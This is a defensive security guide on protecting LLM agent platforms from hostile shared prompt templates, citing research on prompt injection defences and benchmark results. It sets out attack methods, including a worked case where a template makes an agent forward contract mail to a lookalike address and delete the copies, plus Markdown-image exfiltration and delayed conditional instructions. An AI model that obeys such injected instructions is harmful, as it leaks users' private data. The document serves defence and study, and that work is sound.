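A template should have only the access that it declares and that the person running it already has. For example, if a template declares that it reads the sales folder, a finance director can use it to read that folder but not the salary files that the director can also open. When a trainee without access to the sales folder runs it, it can read nothing. The template author's rights don't count, so an administrator's template doesn't give administrator access to everyone who uses it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends capping an agent's access at the user's own and reducing it further where possible.

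The server has to enforce the declaration as a limit. The tool lists in skills don't do this, since they only let the listed tools run without a confirmation prompt. Declarations also need to be narrow, such as "read the last seven days of mail" instead of "mail access", which exposes the whole mailbox.

### System prompt or user message

If a platform puts a user-written template in the system prompt, the model will usually follow it, even late in a long conversation. But the template has the same authority as the developer's text, so a hostile author can use it to contradict the platform's rules.

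A template sent as a user message ranks lower than one sent as a system message. In chatbot experiments by Kaya and colleagues, attackers triggered unauthorised tasks such as coding in 25–100% of cases when a plugin broke the boundaries between roles, but in 0–25% when it kept them. These figures do not measure how faithfully a model follows a legitimate template. A legitimate template's instructions might also lose some of their effect in the user role, as the planted instruction did in the *BadTemplate* experiments.

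PromptArmor's *Data exfiltration in OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI advises developers not to put untrusted variables in developer messages, which outrank user messages. The same reasoning applies to a template written by another user. A platform can keep a short system prompt of its own, send the template as a user message and put each document in a separate message with a lower rank. For a custom assistant that has to keep following its instructions through a long conversation, the developer can run the same test conversations with the template in the system prompt and in a user message. If the assistant works well enough only with the template in the system prompt, the platform can reserve that placement for templates that have had a full human review.

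The malicious Slack link in the chatbot experiments showed that neither placement protects tools well, so the platform's code, not the model, should decide which actions a template may take.

### Restricting tools, destinations and combinations

A template for summarising contracts does not need to send email, so the platform should not give the model the mail tool when it runs that template. The model then cannot send email, whatever instructions the template contains.

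This works less well when the tool is a command line. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose only tool ran one shell command per turn, which let them read files, install software and contact outside servers. For such agents, the platform has to restrict which files and network connections the commands can use. Even a short list of permitted commands may allow too much. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent limited to finding and moving files could still copy sensitive ones to a public network drive.

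In the *INFUSE* tests, warnings in the prompt reduced the average success rate of a subset of especially successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%, which still left a substantial risk. The warnings also reduced usefulness by an amount that varied between models. The attacks came from the agents' surroundings, such as files and terminal output. A hostile template could also contradict the warnings directly.

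A list of permitted network destinations limits where an agent can send data. It should not include services where anyone can receive uploads, such as public file-sharing sites. The user's browser can also leak data. If the model's answer contains a Markdown image, the browser requests the image from its address, which can point to the attacker's server and include private data. Vercel advises developers not to render Markdown or HTML from a model directly.

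In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) links to his earlier post on the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. An agent with all three can read a hostile document, collect the user's data and send it away. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. A hostile template is itself untrusted content, so it needs only the other two. A platform should therefore not give a template from an unfamiliar author access to both private data and a way to send it out.

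Some templates need to send or delete things, and the platform can ask the user to confirm each time. The confirmation window should show the recipient, text and attachments from the tool call, with hidden characters made visible, rather than the model's description of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even vigilant users can miss data encoded in non-printing characters. They also advise against exempting internal email from confirmation, because an attacker could use it to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous.

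### Agent designs that resist injected instructions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for agents that handle untrusted text. In all six, once an agent has read such text, the text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The last column of the table shows how each design applies to a hostile template instead of a hostile document.

| Design | How it restrains a hostile document | What a hostile template could still do |
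|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Choose the wrong action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any document | Put a harmful call in the plan |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the question, or what happens to the answers |
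| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but sees no untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Instruct the model that has the tools |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before it processes any untrusted text | Have a harmful step written into the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

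Most of these designs trust the user's request, and a saved template usually arrives as part of that request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that plan-then-execute does not stop an injection in the user's prompt. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies the same gap in CaMeL, a research system that uses the code-then-execute design and assumes the user's first message is benign. The paper proposes screening that message and checking the agent's output for suspicious links and instructions.

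A platform could have the reviewer approve a template's tool calls along with its text. Many templates repeat the same steps on every run, so their tool calls are known in advance. The server would refuse any other call, so hostile wording could still misuse the approved calls but could not add new ones.

Data can also leak through an approved step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a dual-LLM agent that can read private notes and send a reply. An injected instruction cannot add a tool call, but it can make the reading model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends. The system can tag private data and block tagged text from leaving. But if the plan branches on a private value, an observer may be able to infer that value from the agent's actions. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this.

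Attackers can also get around plan-then-execute by waiting for the next plan. Brodt and colleagues describe injected text that leaves a conditional instruction in the conversation, such as one that takes effect when the user says thanks. The agent then acts on it in a later turn.

A template written without malicious intent can also weaken the design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a test in which the user's task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. With CaMeL's policy checks switched off, an attacker who controlled the file could therefore choose which tools were called. Turning the checks on blocked every attack but made CaMeL far less useful. A template that says "follow the checklist in the attached file" carries the same risk.

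*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured that loss of usefulness for four systems. At the start of a task, Tool Filter chooses the available tools and CaMeL fixes a whole program. Progent updates the agent's tool permissions as it works, and DRIFT makes an initial plan but can approve departures from it. The test had 60 ordinary tasks and 560 combinations of a task with an attack. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model.

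| System | GPT-4o: tasks completed without an attack | GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o mini: tasks completed without an attack | GPT-4o mini: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53% | 38% | 45% | 50% |
| Tool Filter | 8% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% | 15% | 2% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks. Each task required the agent to change its plan along the way and follow a helpful instruction from outside text, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL could not do this because it fixes its program in advance. It kept most of its usefulness on AgentDojo, an older test in which only 6 of 97 tasks need such replanning. A template that repeats the same steps every week is closer to AgentDojo's tasks, so the zero completion rate probably overstates the loss of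 usefulness for routine templates, though the loss could be severe for an open-ended assistant.

Newer defences reduce task completion less. In the GPT-4o mini tests, ROPE completed 30% of tasks and let 4% of attacks through. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite the code that controls the agent, and the version they selected completed 47% of tasks while 3% of attacks succeeded. But they developed that code on the same tasks, so it may do worse on others. Some of their figures for rival systems also look doubtful. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 510 of 560 attacks succeeded against Progent, compared with 180 without any defence. Restricting tools should not make attacks more successful, so their copy of Progent may not have worked as intended.

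### A hostile report template under three configurations

Suppose a "weekly report" template reads the user's mail from the past seven days and sends a summary to the user's manager. One line also tells the agent to forward messages about contracts to an outside address that resembles the company's archive address. The reviewer mistook it for the real one and approved the template.

**With no limits**, the agent sends the report and then forwards the contract messages. The manager gets a good report, so neither the manager nor the user has reason to look further. Each run gives the attacker another week of correspondence. If the agent can delete mail, the template can have it remove the forwarded copies from the sent folder.

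The agent also reads mail from outsiders, who could plant instructions in their messages. OpenAI reports that one such attack on ChatGPT in 2025 worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails. The agent receives a similar request each week when the report template runs.

**With confirmation only**, the user sees a request to approve each message. Someone who checks the address can stop the theft in the first week, but someone used to approving the report may approve both requests without checking. A more careful attacker would add the false address to the report's copy line, so the user sees only one request. If the attacker is a colleague who normally receives these reports, no address looks wrong, and only the contents could reveal the attack. The agent could also save a hostile memory without asking, unless the platform requires confirmation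 for that too.

With no outgoing channel, the agent can read the mail but cannot send any or contact outside servers, and the platform displays its answer as plain text. The agent leaves the report as a draft. If it tries to forward the contracts, the server blocks the call, and the log entry may be the first sign of the attack. The template can still make the report misleading or put contract details in the draft, which the user might then send without reading closely. This setup adds one manual step a week for the user.

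A company that wants to keep sending reports automatically can have the server look up the manager's address in the staff directory. The model would supply the text but could not choose a recipient. This blocks the archive address and the copy line, though the manager could still receive a false report.

### Withdrawing a template and cleaning up

Once someone reports the template, the platform has to find out who ran it. The log for each run should record the user, the time, the template's identifier and the hash of the version used. The hash is needed because the author may have added the hostile line to a template that was previously safe. The log should also list the tool calls, the memories and files that the run wrote, and any stored items that it loaded. It does not need a full copy of every prompt, and keeping one would create a second store of private documents.

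Deleting the template from the library leaves other copies in use. Users may have cloned it, servers may hold it in a cache, and scheduled jobs may still run it. The server should check a list of withdrawn versions before every run. A clone with one changed word has a different hash and won't match the list, so the platform also needs a record of which version each clone came from. Open conversations still contain the template's text, so the platform should end them or at least warn their users.

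The harm may have spread to sessions that never used the template. Xie and colleagues compare stored prompt injection to taint propagation, in which data from an untrusted source passes through one part of a system after another. A search for the template's original wording can miss hostile text that an agent has summarised in its memory. A platform with complete logs can follow the links instead:

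```
sessions = sessions_that_ran(withdrawn_versions)

repeat:
    items = memories_and_files_written_by(sessions)
    sessions = sessions + sessions_that_loaded(items)
until no new sessions appear
```

This search will also catch harmless items, such as an ordinary report that the user wants to keep. The platform should first hide everything the search finds from its agents, then let the user or an investigator decide what to restore and what to delete. The company can't recall emails that have already been sent outside it. If the stolen messages contained passwords, the company has to replace those passwords, and it may have to inform the customers whose contracts leaked.

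Discovering a malicious template early greatly reduces the number of saved memories and files to check. Suppose 200 people each run a template once every working day, one run in ten saves a memory or file, and each saved item takes five minutes to check. After one day, there have been 200 runs, leaving 20 items that take less than two hours to check. After three weeks, or 15 working days, there have been 3,000 runs, leaving 300 items that take 25 hours.

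A platform can limit the damage further by releasing a new template to a small group first. If only ten people can use it during the first week, they make at most 50 runs before it reaches everyone else. This helps only if somebody checks the log during that week, especially for refused tool calls and unfamiliar recipients.

### What public guidance asks for

OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, lists prompt injection as a top threat to AI applications. It makes the usual distinction between direct and indirect attacks, but a colleague's template does not fit neatly into either category. A developer who treats such a template as ordinary user input may trust it too much.

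OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* highlights the need to protect user input and be careful with MCP tool calls in chat workflows. Besides the rule on untrusted variables, PromptArmor's list of OpenAI's recommendations includes human approval, structured outputs, recent models and Guardrails, which checks text between steps. PromptArmor got past a Guardrails step with a prompt injection. Structured outputs, which confine an answer to a fixed format, can stop free text from passing between steps, but a weekly report has to contain free text.

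Xie and colleagues propose that a system control what text it saves, when saved text may enter a later session and how much that text may then influence the agent. These rules would apply to any stored text and would suit templates well, but the researchers propose them as future work and have not tested them. Vercel's advice and PromptArmor's list do not mention saved templates, version logs or withdrawal, so developers who follow them still have to design those parts themselves.
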